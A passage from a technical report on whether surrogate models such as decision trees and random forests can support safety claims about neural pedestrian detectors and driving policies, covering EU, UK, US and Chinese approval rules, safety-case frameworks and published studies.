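Under those criteria, the manufacturer must compare the model with the real world, using measures such as the detection rate, and justify the difference it will tolerate. A match between the tree and the detector on synthetic images would not be enough, because the detector might behave differently on real ones. The validation scenarios must cover as much of the ODD as possible and be sufficient for the tools to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validation scope. For a surrogate, this amounts to justifying the transfer step for inputs on which nobody has compared the surrogate with the network.

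The manufacturer must also quantify uncertainty and trace its effect on the final results. Road tests might suggest, for example, that the detector misses between 2 and 6 percent of pedestrians in fog. A simulation that assumed 4 percent would produce a single collision rate. Running it with 2 and 6 percent as well would show how much that rate could vary, and the manufacturer might then need to add a safety margin. If the surrogate randomly selects which pedestrians to miss, the manufacturer must measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat any simulated drive exactly.

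As part of this assessment, the regulation requires manufacturers to search the range of possible inputs for combinations that make a model behave unrealistically. Engineers can check an interpretable surrogate such as a small tree by reading every branch, which they cannot do with a large neural simulator. They would notice, for example, if the tree predicted better detection at greater distances.

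The documentation goes into a "simulation handbook", which must identify the version of each model and the data behind it. The manufacturer must store every version that produced data for certification. The EU regulation allows simulation to supplement physical testing but not to replace the required physical tests, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests.

### The European Union

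The EU regulation addresses cases like the missed pedestrian. It lists low sunlight glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario, and its definition of operational safety covers hazards from missed detections. It applies to driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs or in a parking facility.

The regulation's documentation rules come close to requiring an explanation of the system's behaviour. A manufacturer must list every input and sensed variable, give its working range and describe how it affects that behaviour. This is straightforward for a speed sensor, but nobody can describe what each of the millions of pixel values in a camera image does. The manufacturer would have to use broader terms, such as rain, glare and distance, and could use a surrogate to produce this description. The regulation does not specify how accurate the description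 must be.

The authority also spot-checks whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical". This requirement applies to the argument, not the network. An argument that treated the tree as equivalent to the detector could be easy to understand but wrong.

The manufacturer must show that the system will not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A detector that performs well on average but poorly in low sun could pass the overall comparison and fail the one for crossings at sunset.

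The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout for the physical tests. The minimum set includes a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, including when objects such as a ball or a shopping bag are present. For untested conditions that may occur within the ODD, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control. No test results exist to confirm that a surrogate matches the network in these conditions, though developers may be most tempted to rely on one here because it makes predictions for them.

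Whether an authority would notice the problem depends partly on what its assessors know. The regulation requires them to be competent in ISO 26262 and in the forerunner of ISO 21448, but it does not specify an equivalent qualification in machine learning.

Until 2026, the EU's approval scheme for driverless vehicles limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking, which lets a car park itself at up to 30 km/h. Manufacturers must specify the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. Testers then place an object of that size in awkward spots, such as behind a curve or just past the bottom of a ramp. This tests the perception system directly, without an explanation of how it works.

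A separate EU act brings supervised systems under Regulation 171 into the EU's approval of whole vehicles produced in unlimited numbers. This category of systems is the relevant one for Tesla's FSD.

Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act do not apply directly to automated vehicles, which are covered by vehicle type-approval law. Under Article 109, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in these vehicles. One requirement is that a system be transparent enough for the people who deploy it to interpret its output.

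The Commission could therefore add a transparency requirement to the vehicle rules, and a surrogate might help to meet it. It did not make that connection in the March 2026 amendment, since the recitals, which explain the changes, do not mention the AI Act. The phrase "take into account" also leaves the Commission considerable discretion. A surrogate that helps a fleet operator interpret the system's output might be far too rough to prove that a detector is safe.

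### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to later rules, including any that Britain takes from UN Regulation 185, and what a manufacturer would have to submit about a neural network depends largely on these. In 2025 the government planned to implement the whole system in the second half of 2027.

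In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA helped write the global regulation, but the UN's adoption of it did not change US law. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, through a year-long consultation that opened on 31 July 2026. Possible chapters include safety cases and advanced testing methods. Another notice, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), concerns exemptions for the commercial deployment of automated vehicles.

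Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that several bills in Congress could create a federal framework and reform the exemption process, but they were still proposals in June 2026. For now, federal law gives a surrogate no formal role before a vehicle goes on the road. A surrogate is more likely to be useful afterwards, for example in answering questions like those NHTSA asked Tesla about reduced visibility.

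China is preparing its own regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that the text was based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the national system. A safety case written for the UN rules may therefore need extra evidence in China.

### What approvals reveal about the evidence

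Public approval documents don't reliably show whether anyone has used a surrogate. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer divides its documentation into three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval, and a fuller package goes to the authority. The detailed safety analysis, which may contain trade secrets, stays with the manufacturer, where the authority can inspect it.

A surrogate would most naturally belong in that confidential analysis. The template for the results annexed to the certificate has space for the assessment method, test scenarios and conclusions, but no heading for explanation methods, so a manufacturer may have used a surrogate even if the certificate does not mention one.

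The public announcements of two German approvals do not show whether surrogate models were part of the safety evidence. In December 2021 the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives by itself in limited conditions but can ask the human to take over (level 3). The KBA relied on an earlier UN regulation for automated lane keeping, which combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation with physical tests. In November 2022 Mercedes-Benz and Bosch received approval for a parking system at Stuttgart airport that needs no human to take over (level 4). The announcements described where and how the systems could operate but did not include the safety analyses.

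Aurora, a US developer of driverless trucks, has been more open about the structure of its safety argument. It published a safety case framework in 2021, and in 2025 it announced that it had completed the safety case for driverless trips between Dallas and Houston. The framework shows the claims Aurora intends to support, but not the test results and analyses behind them, which would include any surrogate model.

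A 2024 study of Waymo by the insurer Swiss Re is easier to judge because its method is public. The researchers, who included Waymo employees, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless operation with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The study did not use a surrogate. It is strong evidence about the whole vehicle in the places where it drove, but it cannot show the conditions in which the detector is weak.

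| Case | Evidence described in public | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, approved by the KBA | Legal basis and operating limits | Not disclosed |
| Parking system at Stuttgart airport | Location and type of operation | Not disclosed |
| Aurora's driverless trucks | Structure and claims of the safety case | Not disclosed |
| Swiss Re's study of Waymo | Insurance claims and miles driven | Not used |

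No authority in these cases is publicly known to have accepted or rejected a surrogate as safety evidence. A developer who wants to rely on one will therefore have to justify it on its merits, starting with the exact claim it is meant to support.

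## Choosing the claim a surrogate is to support

A decision tree may be accurate enough to justify further tests of a pedestrian detector but not nearly accurate enough to show that the detector is safe. Developers should choose the claim a tree is to support before they fit it, because the claim determines how accurate the tree must be and on which images. In *Interpretability techniques*, part of the University of York's guidance on assurance, Ward similarly recommends defining what people need to understand about the system before choosing a technique.

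### Four claims, from least to most demanding

The least demanding claim is that certain conditions are worth testing. Suppose one branch of the tree predicts misses when a pedestrian in dark clothing stands in front of a hedge. Engineers stage that scene on a test track and run the detector. If it misses the pedestrian, they have found a triggering condition and can cite the test result rather than the tree in the safety case. If it finds the pedestrian, they have lost some time. Even an inaccurate tree can support this claim, but only if its suggestions reveal more failures than randomly chosen scenes would. Developers who treat the suggestions as a complete list are claiming that the detector has no other triggering conditions, which needs far more support.

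A tree can also help explain errors that engineers already know about. If the detector missed 60 pedestrians during road tests, and 45 of them fall in the tree's low-sun branch, the developer might conclude that glare caused those 45 misses and add images with glare to the training data. The tree only has to describe past errors, so its accuracy on new images matters less. The claim that glare caused the misses fails if the cause was something else that accompanies low sun, such as long shadows. Engineers can check this by changing one condition at a time. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the developer also now has two models to troubleshoot. If an explanation makes no sense, the fault may lie in the detector or in the tree.

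A third kind of claim is that the detector relies on sensible features. A developer might want to show that it recognises pedestrians by their shape, not by the painted stripes of crossings where they often stand. A detector that relied on stripes could do well in tests at crossings but miss people elsewhere. A tree that splits on whether the pedestrian's legs are visible, and never on stripes, seems reassuring.

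Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Likewise, if visible legs and painted stripes nearly always occur together in the test images, a tree that uses legs will agree with a detector that uses stripes. Higher fidelity on those images would not expose the difference. The developer would need images that show one feature without the other, such as images of people far from any crossing.

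The most demanding claim is that the detector has a safety property, for example that in daylight, when the sun is not low, it finds unobstructed pedestrians within 50 metres. To support this claim, the tree must stand in for the detector on untested images. It must give the same outputs as the detector across the whole ODD, though it need not use the same features. A single group of images on which the two differ could defeat the claim, and the developer may not know that the group exists.

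### The argument for a safety property

In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The surrogate has property P.
2. The surrogate's outputs match the component's outputs, within a stated error, on a stated set of inputs.
3. Those inputs represent the ODD.
4. Therefore, the component has property P in the ODD.

The move to the conclusion is the transfer step. Each premise has its own defeater, and so does the transfer step itself.

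The first premise is the easiest to check, because an assessor can read the tree. But P may be the wrong property. The tree uses labels such as "unobstructed", which people or software have attached to the images. If the annotators used that label only for people visible from head to toe, P does not cover a child standing behind a low wall, and the child would be at risk even though the tree has the property.

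The second premise fails if the disagreements cluster in one dangerous condition, such as deep shade in the earlier example. The stated error is also unreliable if engineers calculated it on the images they used to fit the tree. Some disagreement is almost inevitable because the tree gives the same prediction for any two images with the same labels, while the detector may find the pedestrian in only one of them.

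The third premise fails if the images leave out part of the ODD, for instance because the developer collected them all in one dry city. This premise can never be completely secure because, as Burton explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), nobody can perfectly characterise the true distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving. There may not even be a complete definition of a pedestrian. Burton and Herd discuss that problem in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) and suggest, as one remedy, requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not.

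Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. Suppose the tree predicts no misses under the conditions in P and matches the detector on 98 percent of the images. The detector could still miss 2 percent of the pedestrians, which is 20 times the permitted number if the safety requirement allows one miss in 1,000. The conclusion therefore has to be that the detector has P except on at most a certain share of inputs. A statistical match cannot establish that the detector has a property that allows no exceptions.

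Burton and Herd's paper offers a way to organise these doubts, building on earlier work that distinguishes confidence in an argument's context, evidence and inferences. In the surrogate argument, the first two premises are evidence, the third concerns context, and the transfer step is an inference. Strengthening one of these does not fix a weakness in another. For example, a million test images would let a developer state the 98 percent figure very precisely, but would not make it more relevant to the claim.

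### Where the evidence fits in a safety case

Developers rarely need to design the whole argument themselves. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides templates for the safety case of a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the scope of the safety case and the component's role in the system.
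2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the machine-learning model.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and select a version.
5. Verify it on data that the development team has not used.
6. Integrate it into the vehicle and monitor it.

Each stage ends with a template argument that developers complete with their own evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that it yields 34 pieces of evidence.

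AMLAS organises the work of assurance, whereas Burton's causal model describes how a machine-learning component comes to cause harm. It develops an earlier, informal version by Burton and colleagues. In the low-sun example, the chain might run as follows:

- Cause: the training data contains too few images with low sun.
- Insufficiency: the detector does not generalise to such images.
- Triggering condition: the car drives toward a low sun.
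- Error: the detector returns no box for the woman on the crossing.
- Failure: later checks, such as a comparison with radar, do not catch the error, and the car does not brake.

Burton then distinguishes four categories of evidence. Developers can measure the failure rate directly, analyse the model's insufficiencies, show that measures in the running system catch errors, or show that design measures prevent them. Neither framework was designed around surrogates, but each of the four claims has a plausible place in both:

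| Claim | Place in AMLAS | Place in Burton's model |
|---|---|---|
| Certain conditions are worth testing | Choice of verification data | Analysis of triggering conditions |
| A condition explains known errors | Feedback from verification to requirements and data | Tracing failures back to their causes |
| The component relies on sensible features | No obvious place | "Introspective measures" of the model |
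| The component has a safety property | Formal verification | Indirect substitute for measuring the failure rate |

Finding test conditions is the most natural use for a surrogate. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, and that the people who gather it should have an "adversarial mindset". A tree that points to likely failures helps them find such cases. When verification reveals a failure, developers following AMLAS return to earlier stages, where an explanation of the error can help them decide whether to change the requirements or collect more data.

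The claim about sensible features is harder to link to a safety requirement because, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. A developer would have to connect the features to one of these, for instance by arguing that a detector using shape will also work away from crossings. Burton is similarly cautious about introspective measures, which include methods for explaining a model's calculations. They may not measure anything that leads to errors, but they can increase confidence in other analyses.

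For a safety property, the relevant template is for formal verification, in which developers prove properties of a mathematical model. It includes a claim that the formal model is "sufficiently representative" of the machine-learning model and its operating environment. If the formal model is a decision tree, this claim covers the second and third premises of the surrogate argument. The template also calls for a justification that the proven properties capture the intent of the safety requirement, which addresses the main weakness of the first premise.

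Paterson and colleagues illustrate formal verification with the stop-sign detector described earlier. They combine a mathematical model of fog with the neural network itself, so only the fog is approximated. A developer who replaced the network with a surrogate tree would have to justify that approximation as well.

The wording of the requirement matters too. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement that a detector 50 metres from a crossing identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. They turn this into a rule that none of the model's boxes may be more than 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A tree that predicts only whether the detector finds a pedestrian could not support that rule, however high its fidelity, because it contains no information about box size.

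The network may also change before it reaches the car. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's parameters less precisely. This may reduce performance, so they repeat the verification on that hardware. A developer who relied on a surrogate would also have to measure its fidelity again, because the surrogate describes the laboratory version of the network.

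Burton's formal definition of safety shows why the strongest claim is so demanding. Let A(i) mean that input i meets the assumptions about the operating domain, such as the weather and road type, and let M(i) be the output for that input. G is the guarantee, for example that the output includes every pedestrian within a certain distance. The system is safe if:

**For every input i: if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) is true.**

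Nobody can prove the guarantee for all inputs to a realistic driving system, so developers try to show that it holds with at least a set probability, weighting each input by how often it occurs in the ODD. They infer this from limited evidence, and Burton calls the inference a "leap of faith" that should be as small as possible. Using a surrogate S adds a second leap, because the developer shows that G(i, S(i)) is true and relies on S(i) being close to M(i).

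### Whether explanation is needed at all

All of this assumes that the component is worth explaining. Researchers disagree about that, and about whether a separate model is the right way to explain it.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, make a careful case in favour. They built a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean reinserting it urgently, while leaving it in too long exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia.

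They used explanation methods at three points. First, during training, they had to decide whether to include patients whose tubes doctors had later reinserted. They trained a network with this group included, took a patient for whom its prediction was wrong, and calculated which training examples had most influenced that prediction. The results suggested that the group was making predictions worse, so they left it out. They then ranked the inputs by importance. Sedation level and the oxygen fraction ranked highest, as doctors would expect, while ethnicity, gender and age had little influence. Finally, they looked for the smallest changes that would reverse the prediction for one patient. At least five inputs had to change, which suggested that the network did not depend too heavily on any one input.

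Jia and colleagues combine these results with performance measures in a partial safety case. They conclude that explanations are valuable but not sufficient, and that clinical trials would often still be necessary. They did not fit a surrogate. They prefer rankings of inputs to extracted rules for this purpose, partly because doctors may distrust a rule even when it is 100 percent accurate on the test data.

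Doctors can judge whether an explanation is medically plausible, but not whether it is true of the network, so an inaccurate explanation that matches their expectations would pass the same check. The approach is also harder to apply to cameras, because a driver cannot interpret a single pixel the way a doctor can interpret a sedation level. Jia and colleagues recognise this and suggest that methods that test for human concepts may work better for images. A decision tree with branches for glare and distance uses human concepts, but the network may not use the same ones.

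A different approach starts with the vehicle's behavior. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers can do much of the safety analysis without considering how the system works inside. Their example is an automated car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. Driving past too fast to stop is hazardous whether a neural network or hand-written code chose the speed.

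The analysis then identifies an insufficiency: the car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians it cannot see. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area. Without explaining the network, engineers can then require that the car respond to hidden pedestrians and that the training data include labelled hidden areas.

Nolte and colleagues list the lack of explanation among the challenges specific to AI, and they do not claim that explanation is unnecessary. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) go further in *Beyond Explainability*, a paper on AI policy in general. They want regulators to make validation of a system's outputs a central requirement, because explanation may be impractical and a misleading explanation can make people trust bad advice. But they add that validation should not become an excuse for opacity where explanation is practical.

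The reply to both is that knowing what the car should do does not show that it will do it. Someone still has to check whether the network responds to hidden pedestrians. Burton and Herd conclude that black-box testing alone is unlikely to provide enough confidence, partly because small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output. Developers also need evidence about where the network is weak. A surrogate could provide some of it, but so could more carefully chosen tests.

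Rudin objects to surrogates themselves. An explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, developers could use the explanation and discard the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and users cannot tell in which cases. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, developers should deploy an interpretable model instead. They may lose little by doing so. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts arrests as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

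One answer is that the same error matters more for some claims than for others. When engineers use a tree to find conditions for testing, a wrong branch leads to an unnecessary test. Some errors are even harmless for a safety property. A tree that predicted a miss in every doubtful case would often be wrong, but in the safe direction, so a developer could use it to choose a cautious ODD. Proving that the tree never errs in the other direction would be difficult.

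An interpretable model may perform worse, and worse performance can also harm people. In the ventilator study, the neural network scored 0.923 at distinguishing patients who were ready from those who were not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best interpretable alternative, logistic regression, scored 0.827. Jia and colleagues agree with Rudin that the interpretable model is preferable when performance is similar, so the dispute is partly about how often a gap exists. Rudin would probably not accept this comparison as decisive, because it tests standard methods on a fixed dataset, whereas developers of an interpretable model would use what they learned from it to improve the data and try again. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, while reprocessing the data in this way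 brought much larger gains.

How far Rudin's advice applies to a car depends on the component. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. Replacing a pedestrian detector with a readable model is therefore much harder than replacing COMPAS. The argument is stronger for a component that decides when to brake, because its inputs, such as distance and speed, are structured data with clear meanings. Rudin finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones on such data.

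## Building a surrogate for perception or prediction

Developers of pedestrian detectors have more reason than most to want a surrogate, because a detector is very hard to replace with a readable model. A detector is also one of the hardest components to imitate, because it computes its output from millions of pixel values, which no readable model can use directly. Engineers therefore give the surrogate a short description of the scene instead.

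### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know in which conditions the detector misses people. Engineers could build a decision tree for this purpose in six steps:

1. Choose the output to imitate. Here it is whether the detector finds a given pedestrian. It could also be the detector's confidence score or the position of its box.
2. Choose inputs that people can read, such as the pedestrian's distance, how much of the body is hidden, the rainfall and the sun's angle. Record them for every pedestrian in the images.
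3. Run the detector on images that played no part in its training. Detectors usually do better on their training images, which would hide some of their weaknesses.
4. Hold back part of the results for testing, ideally from whole drives. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a test on one frame proves little if the tree was fitted to the next.
5. Fit the tree. The fitting algorithm tries many yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the pedestrian more than 30 metres away?", and keeps the one that best separates hits from misses. It then repeats this within each group.
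6. Limit the tree's size, for example to five questions in a row. Without a limit, the algorithm can keep splitting until each branch covers a handful of images and nobody can read the result.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes surrogates that approximate a component's predictions from models of when those predictions are reliable. The tree above models reliability, so the engineers need the correct answer for every image as well as the detector's output, and they have to define what counts as a miss.

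Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, count an object as found if the detector assigns the right class and the area shared by its box and the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. If the detector draws one large box around a group of pedestrians, this rule can count people in the group as missed, even though the car would still brake for them. A surrogate fitted to such results would partly describe errors that endanger nobody.

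Overlapping inputs cause a different problem. If the data includes both the time of day and whether it is night, a tree can split on either, and a reader cannot tell how much each one matters. Ponn and colleagues started with 22 inputs and trained a separate model to predict each one from the other 21. They removed the inputs that these models predicted well, unless removing one made the surrogate much less accurate, and kept 15.

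### What the description leaves out

More data or a deeper tree will not help if the cause of an error is missing from the inputs. Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiss (2023), in *AI for Safety*, found such a gap in a surrogate of their own. After examining its inputs, its data and the model itself, and ruling out other explanations, they identified fog density as a missing input. If a surrogate's errors cluster in a few drives, engineers can check the images from those drives for a factor that nobody recorded.

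Some causes of failure will never appear in a readable description. An attacker can change a few pixels so that a detector misses a pedestrian, although the image looks the same to a person. The recorded distance, weather and occlusion also stay the same, so the surrogate's prediction does not change. Ponn and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave such attacks to cybersecurity.

An input can also be present in the data but hardly vary. Ponn and colleagues used nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, and found that glare had little influence on detection, which they explain by the lack of images with very strong glare in the dataset. A tree fitted to that data would probably have no branch for low sun, and a careless reader might conclude that low sun was harmless.

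Weather data can also cover too narrow a range. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) added weather-station records to part of nuScenes. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, the temperature never fell below 21.7°C, and rainfall never exceeded 3.4 millimetres an hour, about half the usual threshold for heavy rain. The small influence of weather in the results is therefore very little evidence about the effect of fog, snow or downpours. A developer should report the range of each input with the surrogate, so that an assessor can tell whether a condition is harmless or was never tested.

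### Forests and Shapley values

A single small tree is easy to read but often inaccurate. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. Ponn and colleagues compared how well the two predict whether RetinaNet, a camera-based detector, will find an object. The best single tree was 77.3 percent accurate, and the best forest was 82.8 percent accurate. Gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, reached 81.4 percent.

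The forest is a more accurate surrogate, but it is not interpretable. Nobody can read hundreds of trees at once, so engineers need another method to explain it. Ponn and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values from game theory.

Suppose a pedestrian is 40 metres away, the sun is low and a parked car hides half of her body. A forest predicts a 26 percent chance that the detector will find her, while its average prediction for all pedestrians is 80 percent. Shapley values divide the 54-point difference among the three features. The calculation needs the forest's prediction for every combination of known features, averaged over the possible values of the unknown ones:

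| Known features | Predicted chance of detection |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Low sun | 62% |
| Distance | 74% |
| Hidden body | 68% |
| Low sun and distance | 44% |
| Low sun and hidden body | 50% |
| Distance and hidden body | 62% |
| All three | 26% |

The effect of the sun depends on what the forest already has. If the sun is the first feature, the prediction falls by 18 points, from 80 to 62 percent. If it is the last, the prediction falls by 36 points, from 62 to 26 percent. The Shapley value is a feature's average effect over all possible orders:

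| Order in which features become known | Low sun | Distance | Hidden body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, distance, hidden body | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| Sun, hidden body, distance | −18 | −24 | −12 |
| Distance, sun, hidden body | −30 | −6 | −18 |
| Distance, hidden body, sun | −36 | −6 | −12 |
| Hidden body, sun, distance | −18 | −24 | −12 |
| Hidden body, distance, sun | −36 | −6 | −12 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−26** | **−14** | **−14** |

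In general, for n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ M(S ∪ {i}) − M(S) ]**

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include i. M(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The three averages add up to −54, the whole difference. Shapley values always add up to the whole difference. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) calls this property "local accuracy", meaning that the base value and the contributions together exactly equal the model's output. Here the model is the forest, so if the forest wrongly predicts that the detector will find a pedestrian, the Shapley values still add up exactly and explain that false prediction.

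The number of feature combinations that SHAP considers doubles with each added feature, so 15 features produce 32,768. Ponn and colleagues used a faster version that exploits the structure of decision trees. Filling in unknown features can also create impossible scenes, such as heavy rain under a cloudless sky. To avoid this, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters drew the missing values from combinations consistent with the known ones.

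### Results for object detectors

Ponn and colleagues retrained three camera-based detectors on about 60 percent of 850 nuScenes scenes, then ran them on a separate 35 percent of the scenes, which contained 36,000 images and about 126,000 objects. For each detector, they fitted a forest of decision trees to the results from 70 percent of those images and tested it on the rest. The forests' predictions were correct for 81.4 to 84.8 percent of the objects.

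Those figures need a point of comparison. RetinaNet found 69 percent of the objects in the forest's test data, so a model that always predicted "found" would have been right 69 percent of the time. The forest was right 82.6 percent of the time. Its errors were distributed as follows:

| | Forest predicted a miss | Forest predicted a detection |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet missed the object | 8,065 | 3,046 |
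| RetinaNet found the object | 3,195 | 21,658 |

The 3,046 objects in the top right matter most for safety. They make up 27 percent of the objects RetinaNet missed. When the forest predicted a detection, RetinaNet missed the object about one time in eight.

Even these figures may overstate the forests' performance. Ponn and colleagues divided the detectors' data by scene but describe dividing the forests' data by image, so images taken a second apart could have ended up on both sides of the split.

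Ponn and colleagues assume that this accuracy is enough to apply the forest's explanations to the network, but they do not test this transfer step separately. The assumption is reasonable for their main purpose, which is to find challenging test scenarios, but it would be much too weak to support a claim that RetinaNet reliably detects pedestrians.

Several of their clearest findings came from sorting objects into groups and counting how many the detectors found in each, which required no surrogate. The detectors needed an object to cover at least 200 to 400 pixels, found about 20 percent fewer objects seen from the side than from the front or back, and were roughly 10 percent more likely to find adults than children. The forest adds the combined effect of several conditions. For one pedestrian, the short distance and fully visible body raised the predicted chance of detection, while the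 small size in the image lowered it. The predicted chance was 60 percent, slightly below the average of 63 percent, and RetinaNet found the pedestrian.

Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters extended this approach to newer detectors, to lidar and to "ghost" detections of pedestrians who do not exist. They studied three camera-based and three lidar-based detectors. Distance and occlusion affected the camera-based detectors most. The lidar-based detectors were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were moving. A surrogate fitted to detectors that use one type of sensor may therefore be inaccurate for detectors that use another.

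They also compared each forest with simpler statistics that relate one input at a time to the errors. The two methods broadly agreed for most detectors, but not for PointPillars, a lidar-based detector. The simple statistics linked its errors to posture, speed and occlusion, whereas the forest relied mainly on the pedestrian's length, distance and location. This might be because the forest used combinations of inputs, or because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. A developer who had fitted only the forest would not have noticed the conflict.

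Ghost detections are harder to model because there is no real pedestrian to describe. The only information comes from the detector's own box, such as its size and distance.

A surrogate can also predict finer details than whether a detector finds an object. Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assessment*, trained forests to predict three properties of the output of YOLOv5, a widely used detector: its confidence score and its box's errors in position and size. The forests predicted the confidence score reliably only within certain limits, and the position and size errors only when these were small. This is a problem for safety because large errors, such as a box in the wrong lane, could cause a crash, whereas small ones rarely matter.

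### Rules and networks instead of forests

More recently, Salvi and colleagues try to recover the readability that a forest loses by grouping similar operating conditions and attaching a rule to each group. One group might centre on a clear day in a city street with an image contrast of 0.67, and its rule might predict that the detector is reliable there. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning a scene can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree.

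For each group, engineers can calculate the detector's error rate and how uncertain that rate is. If the detector was wrong in 5 percent of 400 examples, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2 percentage points. The method can also update its rules when developers retrain the detector, although someone still has to check the new rules. Salvi and colleagues use the same rules to monitor the detector in the vehicle, which makes the design a hybrid.

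Experts can also decide which conditions can influence which. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each arrow has probabilities attached. Two lidar experts helped choose the factors and arrows. In this network, for example, weather affects the road surface and the light, both of these affect reflections, and reflections affect whether the system detects an object. The probabilities came from about 20,000 examples, recorded mostly on highways near Stuttgart.

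An assessor can question each arrow, which is harder with a split that an algorithm chose. But the experts can leave out a cause, just as a dataset can. The data was also sparse, because Adee and colleagues divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and fitted separate probabilities for each. That left about 140 cells, with an average of roughly 140 examples each to cover every combination of weather, light and occlusion.

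Concept-based models take their inputs from the image instead of from labels. In a concept bottleneck, the network first predicts named concepts, such as "head visible" or "legs visible", and then uses only those to decide whether it has found a pedestrian. Schwalbe (2023), in a presentation for the automotive supplier Continental, lists this among the ways to give a perception network an explainable intermediate output. A concept bottleneck is part of the network's design, not a surrogate for an existing network. Engineers can adapt the idea by training a separate model to recognise the concepts and using its predictions as inputs to a tree, but they then have to check whether those predictions are correct.

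### Extracting a tree from a driving policy

Unlike a detector's outputs, a planner's decisions affect what it encounters next. If a tree imitates a planning network but brakes slightly late, the car ends up closer to the vehicle ahead than it would have under the network's control. Recordings of the network's driving may not include this situation, in which case the tree has not been trained on it and may make a worse mistake.

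The DAgger algorithm addresses this by repeatedly querying the network. Engineers record the network driving in simulation and fit a tree to its actions. They then let the tree drive and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches. They add these situations and actions to the data, fit a new tree and repeat.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, adds a measure of how much each decision matters. On an empty road, it makes little difference whether the car accelerates slightly or holds its speed. Behind a stopped lorry, the wrong choice causes a crash. VIPER gives each situation s the weight:

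**weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)**

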